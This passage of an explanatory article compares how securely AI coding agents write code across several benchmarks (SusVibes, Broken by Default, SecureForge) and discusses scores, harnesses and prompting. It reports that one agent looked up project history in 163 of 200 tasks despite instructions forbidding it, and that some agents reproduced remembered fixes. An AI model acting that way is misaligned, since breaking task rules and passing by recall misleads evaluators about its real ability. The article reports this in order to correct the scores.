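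Veracode's flat average doesn't contradict these gains. Endor Labs tested Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September, after Veracode's latest report, and Veracode tests models without a harness. One of Fable 5.1's successes shows how working as an agent can help. The task was to let users of Home Assistant, a home automation program, read its error log in a web browser. The original code served the log as an ordinary file, so anyone on the network could read it without logging in. Before writing anything, the agent read the project's code for logins and for serving files, and found that ordinary files bypass the login check. It wrote a page that requires a login. An analyser rule or a remembered coding habit would not have been enough, because the danger depended on how the rest of the project worked.

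### Fixes that the models remember

The fixes behind these tasks are public, so a model can pass by finding or remembering the answer. SWE-agent with Opus 4.6 looked up the project's history in 163 of 200 tasks, although the instructions forbade this. Compagna and his colleagues therefore check the agents' actions and withdraw credit when an agent copies a solution or reproduces a fix from its training data, for instance by repeating a long comment from the original word for word.

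This correction changes the ranking:

| Model | Works and is secure, remembered fixes counted | Remembered fixes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |

If remembered fixes are counted, Opus 5 leads, and the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is 9.5 points instead of 17.8. Excluding them is right for measuring how securely a model writes new code. But a language model makes the final decision in suspicious cases, so some of the exclusions may be wrong.

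GPT-6 Astra's 14-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of progress. The check confirmed one copied or remembered fix by Sol and none by Astra, so the correction hardly affects the comparison.

Smaller differences are unreliable because each agent attempts each task only once and Endor Labs has revised some scores. The score for the same test of GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 17.3 per cent in April to 21.8 per cent in June. Scores also depend on the harness. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports that Fable 5 reached 29 per cent in the Cursor harness, about ten points more than in Claude Code. These results do not include the newer versions of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

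These scores don't show what the companies changed in training. The gains could have come from a reward for secure code or from a better general ability to understand a large project. Compagna wrote in April that model providers were beginning to invest in fine-tuning for security and in reinforcement learning with security feedback, but he named no company or model. Tests of hacking ability don't show whether a model writes secure code. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype*, notes that the cybersecurity results Anthropic emphasised for Fable 5 mostly measured offence, and Fable 5 got middling results when it had to write secure code itself.

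### Knowing about a flaw and avoiding it

Models might write insecure code because they lack knowledge of security or because they fail to apply it. Feedback can correct a failure to apply knowledge much more easily than a lack of it. Models from 2024 could already pick the secure program from a pair almost every time, at least when an analyser had determined which one was secure.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tested this more directly, with older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five models each wrote programs for 50 security-sensitive requests, 250 programs in all. The researchers' own tool, COBALT, found a vulnerability in 64.8 per cent of them. When the prompt told the models to follow good security practice and guard against number overflows, the rate fell only to 60.8 per cent, or ten fewer programs.

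For 90 of the original programs, COBALT had used Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, to find an input that would trigger the flaw. Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of these programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7 per cent) as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have the security knowledge but fail to apply it when they write code.

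This conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The models reviewed only programs that COBALT considered vulnerable, so a model that called every program vulnerable would score 100 per cent. Mistral Large did score 100 per cent, but the test cannot show whether it understood the flaws.

Some of the flaws are also doubtful. A typical one is this line of C, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

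```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If the multiplication overflows, the program reserves too little memory and may later write past the end of it. COBALT's example is an `n` of 2³⁰ + 1, which causes an overflow in 32-bit arithmetic but not in the 64-bit arithmetic that an ordinary 64-bit C program uses here. Blain and Noiseux triggered failures in six of seven selected programs, so many of the flaws may be real. However, they founded the company behind COBALT and did not have anyone else check its verdicts.

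SusVibes suggests that knowing the type of weakness isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 three kinds of security instruction:

| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| A general reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| First choose the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Avoid this weakness (the prompt names the right one) | 55.4% | 15.1% |

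Naming the right weakness led to secure code in only about six more tasks. When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, it picked an average of seven types per task, though there was usually only one to find, and still often missed the right one. Some programs that had been secure with the general reminder stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on security and overlooked part of the request. In the Django task, an agent could know about timing attacks and still not notice that one branch of its function finishes too quickly.

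More specific instructions have worked better on smaller programs. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 250 requests for Python programs. The requests sound like ordinary work and mention no attacks. Even when the prompt asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid, Semgrep flagged 23 per cent of the programs on average. The researchers had selected requests that tend to produce flaws, so this rate does not apply to everyday requests.

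They then improved the models' standing instructions automatically. Their system collects programs that Semgrep flags, shows the warnings to a language model, and asks it to rewrite the instructions. The system repeats this and keeps the versions that lead to the fewest warnings. Preparing the instructions for one model costs about $150. In the best result, flagged programs fell by 48 per cent, with little change in how many programs passed their tests.

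Semgrep provided both the feedback and the evaluation, so the real gain in security may be smaller than measured. But the instructions also helped on 203 unseen requests adapted from real developers' sessions with coding agents. The share of programs that passed their tests and triggered no warnings rose by up to 13.5 per cent.

Einstein and colleagues didn't change the models, so the models must already have been able to write the versions that Semgrep accepts. A security reward could probably teach them to write such versions by default, without the long instructions. The flaws in SusVibes look harder to remove by training, because even an agent told which weakness to avoid usually fails to find where it arises in the project.
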